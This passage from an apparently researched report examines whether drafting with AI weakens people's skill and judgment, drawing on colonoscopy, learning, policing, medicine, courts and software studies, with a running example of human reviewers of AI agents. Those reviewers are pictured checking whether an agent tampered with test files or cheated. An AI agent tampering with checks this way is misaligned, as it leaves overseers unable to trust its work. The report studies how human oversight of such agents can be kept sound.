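Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance. The average for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was nearly the same (0.062 and 0.063), but these were too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable change.

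If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to searching the screen less thoroughly. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled less when AI was marking polyps. Such a habit could develop quickly and might also disappear quickly. The doctors had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like, because three months is a short time compared with 27 years.

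### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
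|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group was reliably better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase.

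Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a drop in detection limited to those. AI did not help the trial's experienced doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill.

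Another possible explanation for the less experienced doctors' results is that ordinary practice improved their skills and hid a loss caused by AI. On average, about 17 months passed between their first-phase and third-phase examinations.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not fall after doctors began using it. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", though doctors could have improved over three years for many other reasons.

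Together, these studies suggest that a limited period of AI use is unlikely to do lasting damage to experienced doctors' skills. They don't establish whether doctors search less carefully without AI during periods when they use it regularly. Most reviewers are in that position, because they will keep using AI. Looking for polyps is also a narrower task than judging an agent's intentions, because a doctor knows what kind of growth to look for, while a reviewer may not know in advance what kind of misconduct to expect.

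### After ten minutes with a chatbot

Language models can affect unaided performance much sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes, including this test. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

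The table shows the results for the final three problems. The effect size *d* refers to the difference in problems solved.

| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | *d* | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a test beforehand (585) | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
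| 3: reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with poor arithmetic could reach three by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had access to AI. The effect was then less than half as large, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. With a *d* of 0.20, a randomly chosen person who had worked alone would do better than a randomly chosen AI user about 56% of the time.

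Some of these adults may have lost patience with adding fractions, since they had surely not forgotten how in ten minutes. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and in each experiment the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI make unaided work feel slower and harder. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation.

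Practice may account for some of the rest. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to an earlier practice problem. People who had worked out its answer themselves may have remembered it better than people who got it from the AI, as the generation effect would predict.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This difference may not be an effect of asking for hints, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had access, even though both had worked unaided. The people who chose not to use AI were therefore probably more able or motivated, and the same may be true of those who asked for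 hints.

For a reviewer, losing patience could matter as much as losing skill. Checking whether a change to a test file was a repair may mean reading hundreds of dull log entries, and someone who has just had a model summarise five other logs might give up sooner. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might be gone by the next morning. A reviewer also has professional reasons to persist, unlike an online participant paid a flat fee.

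### Programmers learning a new library

Beginners are more at risk of never gaining a skill than of losing one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

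The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, closer to 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, so a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group did not finish reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

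The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding what is wrong with code and why) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but the result makes sense. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and many of those errors involved the concepts in the quiz. Fixing the errors themselves gave them practice at debugging, a skill that overseers of AI-written code especially need.

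Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
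| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Even people who had the AI write the code scored high if they then tried to understand it. But these groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work. A programmer who asks good questions about finished code might have learned Trio well anyway.

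Some participants retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it, which took longer but did not noticeably improve their quiz scores. This fits with the generation effect, which depends on producing a solution rather than copying one. Retyping an AI draft of a report would probably not help a reviewer either.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show how much either group remembered weeks later. The quiz also covered new material, and Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do while slowing their learning of new skills. Programmers with more than seven years of experience, who were still new to Trio, also scored lower on average if they had used AI.

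### When practising with AI improved people's writing

AI does not always hinder learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught 2,238 people five principles of good professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to scan. Some participants then rewrote a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles for them. Others rewrote it alone, and a third group did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

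The people who had practised with AI typed only about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone, but they wrote better letters in the test (*d* = 0.38). Their advantage was just as large a day later (0.41). When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, about 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

In another experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants did no writing in the practice phase and only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, which they could not edit. They later wrote letters as good as those of people who had practised with the tool, and better than those of people who had practised alone (*d* = 0.37). So people seem to have learned from the example itself, not from working with the AI.

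The size of the benefit depends on how the letters were judged. The main scores came from a language model that rated how well each letter followed the five principles the AI tool applied, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters. But when other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, they picked applicants who had practised with AI 54% of the time and those who had practised alone 50% of the time. The AI users had learned to follow the principles, but this made only a small difference to their chances of being chosen.

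### Why the results differ

Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming, because a finished example in those fields shows less about how to produce one. A good cover letter shows the reader almost everything they need to know about writing one, including how short it is, where the headings go and what comes first. The answer to a fraction problem shows nothing about how to solve it. Code is somewhere in between, because a working program shows which functions to use but not what goes wrong without them.

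An AI draft can show a new reviewer how to organise evidence and state a conclusion clearly in an oversight report, much as it can for a cover letter. But reaching the verdict is more like solving a fraction problem. Reading "the change was a repair" does not teach a reviewer how to tell a repair from tampering. A reviewer who works from good AI drafts may therefore get better at writing reports without getting better at judging agents.

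How much people learned by working alone also varied across these experiments. The programmers got error messages when they had misunderstood something, and the people solving fractions saw the correct solution after each wrong answer. The people rewriting cover letters alone got much less guidance, and a day later they did no better than people who had not practised at all, so AI was being compared with practice that taught little. Reviewing an agent's logs unaided may be more like rewriting cover letters, because a reviewer who clears an agent rarely finds out whether the verdict was right. It may therefore teach people less than programming alone did.

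Motivation could also explain part of the difference. Lira and colleagues paid people for writing well in the test, while Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same, so Lira's participants may have had less reason to give up when they lost access to the AI.

The timing of the tests explains less of the difference in results. Lira and colleagues found a benefit both immediately and a day later, so the delay did not turn a loss into a gain. A delay might still change the size of the losses in the other experiments, but nobody repeated those tests later to find out.

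How to interpret each result depends on what participants already knew. Programmers learning Trio had no skill to lose, so their low scores reflect a failure to learn. The people solving fractions already had the skill and mostly seem to have become less willing or less ready to use it. Only the studies of pilots and endoscopists tested experts after long use of automation or months of AI use, and those studies also had the weakest control groups.

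### Experienced overseers and beginners

An experienced overseer will probably not lose the ability to judge logs after a few months of having AI write the reports, especially if they still read the logs. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well after giving up AI as before, and pilots could still fly by hand after years of automation. The greater risk is that overseers stop following the details because the AI usually gets them right. They might then search less carefully even when they review cases without AI, as may have happened with the Polish doctors. They might not realise it, since nothing in a report shows how carefully its author read the log.

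Experience also goes out of date. A reviewer with ten years of practice may know how earlier agents cheated but be a beginner with a new one, as the veteran programmers were with Trio. Overseers of AI systems probably face this problem more often than pilots or endoscopists, because the systems they judge change quickly. If they let an AI handle their first cases with each new system, they may miss the practice they need to understand how that system behaves.

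New overseers have more to lose, because AI could take over the work they would have learned from. They could still learn from AI drafts if they asked for the reasons behind a draft's conclusion and checked the answer against the log, much as the most successful programmers asked about the code. Programmers can easily test an AI's explanation of code by running the program, but an explanation of why an agent changed a test file is harder to test, and a beginner may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

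No study has tested whether AI drafting makes overseers worse at catching errors. An experiment could first have reviewers judge, without AI, logs that contain known problems. Some would then draft with AI for several months while others wrote their own reports. Afterward, both groups would judge new logs without AI, and the researchers would compare their catch rates and false alarm rates. The experiment would need to include both beginners and experts, and to test people both while AI was still part of their normal work and after they had stopped using it.

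Workplaces may not notice a problem among beginners for years, because experienced colleagues can still catch what the beginners miss. The problem would show when those colleagues left and the people who had learned the job from AI drafts had to check the difficult cases themselves. Bainbridge had the same fear about automated plants, where the first supervisors had once run the process by hand.

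## Evidence from workplaces: police, medicine, courts and software

Unlike short experiments, workplace records can show how people use AI over months of real work, with deadlines and consequences. Someone who checks an AI draft carefully in a laboratory may check the two-hundredth one at work far less carefully, or may have learned by then where the drafts usually go wrong.

The records also have serious gaps. A whole office often starts using AI at once, or the keenest people start first, so researchers have no similar group without AI to compare them with. Many studies rely on what people report about themselves. And errors that nobody catches aren't recorded, so researchers can't tell from the records what share of errors reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers corrected 10 errors in last month's AI drafts. They caught 83% of the errors if the drafts contained 12, but 25% if the drafts contained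 40.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers are in much the same position as the reviewer in the running example, because they sign an account of events and may have to defend it in court months later. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) explains that such programs use a language model to turn the camera's audio into a first draft. The officer then has to review and finish it. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Axon, describes this audio as noisy, with several people speaking in different roles.

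SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts a mistake that became famous in January 2026. A television in the background was playing *The Princess and the Frog*, so a draft report in Heber City, Utah, said an officer had turned into a frog. Anyone would catch that mistake. The post's greater concern is a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he only reached "toward" it. The wrong wording describes a man going for a gun, and it reads just as naturally as the correct one.

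An officer has to remember the moment or replay the recording to catch such an error. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that when software transcribes victims' calls and interviews, officers are unlikely to fix its mistakes, because they won't remember the whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the audio takes a long time. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried such a tool, which also produced summaries and draft reports, and then stopped using it.

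The problem may get worse by the time of a trial, because officers often reread their reports before testifying. If the software added a false detail to the report, the officer may come to remember it as true, as people did after reading a wrong summary of a video they had watched. The officer would then sincerely testify to an error that the software introduced.

Research on these programs has mostly concerned time, not memory. According to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026), Axon claims that Draft One halves the time an officer needs to write a report. But a paper by Adams, Barter and colleagues, cited in *From Weapons to Events* (2026), is titled "Artificial Intelligence Does Not Improve Police Report Writing Speed". Neither claim shows how well officers check the drafts. If officers save no time, they might be correcting the drafts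 carefully, which would be good for accuracy, or the drafts might just be unhelpful.

### Disclosure laws and the first draft

Utah was the first American state to require police to disclose that AI helped write a report, and California became the second in October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press. Under the California law, *Penal Code section 13663*, the officer's signature also verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, but that draft does not count as the officer's statement. The agency must also record who used the AI and which footage the AI worked from.

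Prosecutors have become cautious too. The Wayne County prosecutor issued a warning as a small but growing number of Michigan departments adopt the software (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In Arizona, Maricopa County prosecutors emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

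The campaign group EFF, which supported California's law, argues that keeping the first draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which came from the software. Comparing the draft with the final report shows who supplied the wording, but not what the officer checked or whose idea a rewritten sentence expresses.

The law could be more useful to researchers than to courts. An agency that keeps the first draft, the signed report and the footage can find errors that nobody caught, which most workplaces can't do. Researchers could check the first draft against the footage, count its errors, and see how many remain in the signed report. This would show what share of errors officers catch on the job, at least for errors that the footage can confirm. To test memory as well, researchers would have to question officers before the officers reread their reports.

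Stanley is also concerned that vendors have an interest in what police reports contain. A company that sells police other technology could train its model to leave that technology out of reports or present it favourably. Stanley doesn't claim that any company has done this. A reviewer who uses an AI company's model to write up a review of that company's agent has reason for the same concern.

### Clinical notes from software that listens

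Many doctors now use ambient scribes, programs that record a visit and draft the clinical note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes one that Singapore General Hospital developed, which transcribes the conversation, identifies the speakers and uses a language model to summarise what was said. Studies of scribes mostly measure time, workload and satisfaction. According to *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, early results suggest that doctors close their records sooner and feel less burnt out, but the safety effects of missing or incorrect content need more research.

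It still seems unclear whether doctors remember their patients less well when a scribe writes the notes. A doctor who writes the note has to recall the visit and decide what mattered, which should strengthen memory if the generation effect carries over. But doctors who type during a visit divide their attention. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, doctors using scribes kept eye contact with patients and reported noticing more facial expressions and signs of physical distress. They might therefore remember more about the patient but less of what the note says.

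The available figures on corrections are hard to interpret because the share of AI drafts accepted unchanged does not show how carefully doctors checked them. This applies to AI scribes as well as to AI-drafted replies to patients. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that doctors in a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs unchanged. The researchers concluded that the software summarises visits accurately, although the trial also found some invented or incorrect content.

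The kinds of error are better understood. Doctors in the primary care study found that scribes, which work only from sound, often missed anything the patient did not say aloud, and that they attributed relatives' remarks to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* adds that a draft may keep an earlier statement after the speaker has corrected it. For example, a patient might say they take a tablet twice a day, then remember that it is once. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the visit will probably notice the mistake. A doctor who reads it after seeing twenty more patients may remember only that they discussed the tablet, and miss the mistake.

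Doctors and police officers can compare a draft with their memory of what they witnessed, but a reviewer who has a model summarise a long log has no such memory. Even good results for AI scribes would therefore be an optimistic guide to AI oversight.

### Two withdrawn court orders

In July 2025, two American federal judges had to withdraw or replace rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted state law and made claims that the record did not support. The committee also lists inaccurate quotations that Judge Julien Neals's decision in a New Jersey securities case attributed to the defendants.

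A law clerk to Wingate had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). In Neals's office, a law school intern had used ChatGPT. Neals wrote that the intern did so without authorisation and without telling anyone, according to FedScoop. Both judges told the court administration that the drafts had not gone through the usual review, Reuters (2025) reports, but The Washington Times (2025) notes that both had signed the final rulings.

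The defendants' lawyers found the errors in both cases. Wingate first replaced the order with a corrected version and called the mistakes "clerical". He explained the role of AI only after the committee's chairman asked. Both judges have since changed their procedures. In Wingate's office, a second law clerk must now review every draft independently before the judge sees it, according to Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025).

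These cases are poor evidence that AI drafting weakens memory, because nobody seems to have checked the drafts properly in the first place. They do show that AI changes what people can assume when they sign a draft someone else prepared. Judges used to be able to assume that the clerk who drafted a ruling had read the case file. If the clerk used AI for some of the drafting, the judge can no longer tell from a fluent paragraph whether anyone worked it out from the file.

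Most of the errors in these rulings were errors of fact, so a second clerk, even with more critical distance from the draft, could catch them only by checking the file. The defendants' lawyers knew the file well and had a strong reason to look for mistakes. When a reviewer wrongly clears an AI agent, there is usually no opposing side to complain.

Two cases also can't show whether AI makes court orders worse overall. Courts make mistakes without AI too, as the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles suggests. Invented people and quotations may be easier to notice than other mistakes, and more likely to make the news.

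### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies keep far better records than courts, because their systems log every change to the code and who approved it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

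Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

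Human reviewing did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests before the target and 310 after it.

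| What human reviewers did | Before (100 pull requests) | April 2026 (310 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Did not review at all | 11 | about 99 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without any human review rose about ninefold. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to review, so reviewers were not neglecting AI's work in particular.

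Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the number of human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote at least as many comments on each contributor's work as before, but spread them over almost three times as much code. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate. In the suspected chain, then, people may come to know less about each piece of work even if they try as hard as ever.

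### Does a steady revert rate mean that people understand the code?

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted AI. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is fairly good evidence. If human reviewers had been preventing many obvious failures and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have risen when human review declined.

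But the revert rate is a poor measure of understanding. A team reverts a change when somebody notices a problem and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it, and neither step requires knowing why the code failed. A loss of understanding could raise the rate, because a developer who can't explain a failure may revert the change instead of fixing it. It could also lower the rate, if nobody understands the code well enough to notice that it is wrong.

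Growth in the number of merged changes can also hide a problem. Suppose 2% of changes are bad and teams take several months to find and revert them. If a company merged 1,000 changes a month back then and merges 3,000 now, it will revert about 20 this month, or 0.7% of the current total. He and colleagues mention this dilution and add that revert counts don't capture defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

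They also checked whether developers were repairing AI-written code instead of reverting it. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. This check could not detect repairs by other people or problems that surfaced later. The paper also reports that AI-labelled pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning that a smaller share of them undid earlier changes. This does not show that AI-written changes were themselves reverted less often.

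In the running example, a revert would be like the testing institute withdrawing its report. A low number of withdrawals could mean that the reports are sound or that nobody has reopened the cases.

### Explaining and maintaining AI-written code

An experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers comes close to testing every step from AI drafting to missed errors. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. In a surprise test, participants then had to find, without help, small faults that the researchers had planted, such as a minus sign in place of a plus.

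| Program | Faults found | Average time searching | Correct lines wrongly marked as faults | Share of found faults that people said they found by remembering the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 3 | 59.3% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 4 | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 17 | Not applicable |

Each participant had written one program alone and one with the chatbot. Each program contained four faults, making 140 in each set. Participants found about 124 of the faults in the programs they had written alone and 112 of those in the programs written with the chatbot. By their own account, they found roughly 74 of the first group and 38 of the second by remembering the original code, and the rest, roughly 50 and 74, in other ways, such as working through the logic. With the chatbot programs, they therefore found about 36 fewer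 faults from memory but made up about two thirds of that difference by finding 24 more in other ways.

This supports the suspected chain better than the essay and proofreading experiments do, because the same people remembered less and also caught fewer errors. The loss was modest and is uncertain, because the main statistical test compared the time people took per fault found in the two kinds of program, and the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.043).

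Participants had also started with programs that passed the researchers' tests, so they remembered a correct version. If a chatbot makes a real mistake, the code is wrong from the start, and remembering it won't reveal the mistake. Participants took the test in the same session, and each program was a single short function, so the gap could be bigger after a month or with a larger system.

The chatbot cut programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, which would have left plenty of time to study the code, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking. One person said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self," and ten admitted they had looked over the generated code only superficially.

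Handing over more of the work seems to weaken understanding further. The same paper describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower at recalling their code and explaining its purpose than those who used a chatbot.

People often maintain code they did not write, and then the quality of the code matters more than the author's memory of it. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), cited by He and colleagues, found no extra difficulty when new developers extended code that others had written with AI. But Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that code in open-source projects needed more rework after the projects adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5%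 more code and wrote 19% less of their own. If writing code keeps their skills sharp, the people whom projects rely on to catch errors are getting less practice.

Some teams no longer try to understand the code before repairing it. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving bugs to an AI because "people cannot understand the code", then running tests on the result. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) points out that this loss of understanding can go unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. Code reviewers will notice it only if they ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as what the code does.

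### What workers report about themselves

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. The survey can't show that trusting AI caused people to think less, because they may have trusted it most with easy tasks that needed little thought.

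People are also unreliable judges of how AI affects their work. In a study by the research organisation METR, experienced developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had made them 19% slower. People may be somewhat better at judging their own understanding. In the fault-finding experiment, those who rated their understanding of a program more highly also found its faults faster. But 18 of the 33 people who rated their understanding rated it the same for the program they had written alone and the one from the chatbot, so a survey could easily miss a small loss of understanding.

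The most relevant survey for AI oversight comes from Anthropic (2025), a company that builds AI, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using its model Claude in about 60% of their work, though more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. Some described a "paradox of supervision", in which they need coding skills to supervise Claude but relying on Claude may weaken those skills. One said they worried "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about their own skills. Another used to explore a tool's settings and could answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now had to ask the AI.

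Others disagreed. One engineer said AI still made them think problems through carefully. Another was sure their skills were fading but said these could come back if needed. Some solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

Anthropic acknowledges that the answers were not anonymous and that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. That makes their worries somewhat more believable, since they had little to gain by voicing them to their employer. However, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part, and nobody tested whether the worried engineers had become worse at catching Claude's mistakes.

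The survey also describes an earlier stage of automation, in which Claude led a task by doing most of it while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026. They quote an employee on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

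## Tests of drafting arrangements meant to protect the reviewer's judgment

Reviewers could keep drafting with AI but change which parts of the work they give it, or when. Researchers and tool makers have proposed several such arrangements, each aimed at a different step by which AI drafting is suspected of weakening reviewers' grasp of their own judgments. Most of the tests measured how people felt about the text, and few counted the errors people caught.

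| Arrangement | What it is meant to protect | Tested on catching AI errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing longer prompts | Ownership | No, only on ownership and effort |
| AI comments instead of AI rewriting | Ownership and control | No, only on ownership, effort and size of edits |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Independence from the AI's mistakes | Yes, in short decisions but not in drafted reports |
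| Answering set questions about an AI draft | Attention during the review | Yes, with planted errors |
| Logging who supplied what | Source memory | No |
| Explaining the reasons again later | Memory for the reasons | No |

### Writing longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts harder to submit. Participants wrote prompts for short stories, first with an ordinary chatbot and then with two altered ones. If a prompt was under 150 words, participants had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute with one altered chatbot, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times with the other. The penalty shrank as the prompt got longer. In a second experiment, new participants also saw AI-written questions suggesting what to add.

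The table shows the median results, with ownership and effort on scales from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Interface | Words in prompt | Ownership | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (29 people) | Ordinary | 15 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | Hold the button | 35 | 41 | 20 |
| 1 | Move the slider | 49 | 48 | 20 |
| 2, with suggestions (30 people) | Ordinary | 19 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | Hold the button | 155 | 59 | 50 |
| 2 | Move the slider | 151 | 49 | 45 |

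Both altered interfaces increased participants' sense of ownership, but also their frustration. The suggestions made the prompts more than 100 words longer but did not reliably increase ownership further. Because everyone used the ordinary chatbot first, some of the gain in ownership may have come from participants becoming more engaged in the task over time.

Ownership was more closely related to mental demand (correlations of 0.50 and 0.62) than to the number of words (0.28 and 0.37). One participant felt more connected to the story after moving the slider "since I sort of had to work for it". Moving a slider adds nothing to a story, so people can apparently feel more ownership without thinking harder about the content. A reviewer could likewise move a slider repeatedly without learning any more about the log. A form requiring the verdict and the log entries behind it would be more useful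 than a word count, but Joshi and Vogel did not test such a form.

### Comments instead of rewriting

Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people felt less ownership when the AI wrote the text than when it edited theirs. Participants would still accept lower pay in exchange for the AI's help.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways an AI can help with editing. The analysis covers 22 students, who revised mediocre essays by other people. In one condition, the AI replied in a chat window, often with a rewritten passage or essay. In the other, it attached short comments to particular passages.

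When the students were correcting grammar and wording, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. They changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. When they were improving the argument and structure, they still pasted less from the comments, but the share of the essay they changed did not differ reliably between the two. Their average agreement with "I am the main contributor to the content of this revision" was 2.3 out of 5 with the chat and 4.0 with the comments. They also rated the chat less mentally demanding, at 52 out of 100 compared with 81 for the comments.

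One student said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." Comments make it harder to copy a whole revision because the writer has to decide on each change. But Lou and colleagues did not test whether students rejected bad advice, and smaller edits could mean more precise corrections or missed problems. Comments also can't help with an omission unless the AI notices it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

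Experiments in which people judged before seeing an AI's suggestion did measure errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others, depending on their group, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Results did not differ reliably among these three designs, so the researchers pooled them.

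When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% of the time with the slower designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs closed a little under half of the gap. Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% and 57%). People found the slower designs more complex but not more difficult, and liked them about as much.

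The benefit was smaller among professionals. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, while eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. On the findings that experts usually agree about, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

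Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists down, but they rated the AI only 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 among those who saw it immediately. Those who judged first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. People seem to keep an answer once they have committed to it, which protects them from the AI's mistakes but also keeps them from benefiting when it is right.

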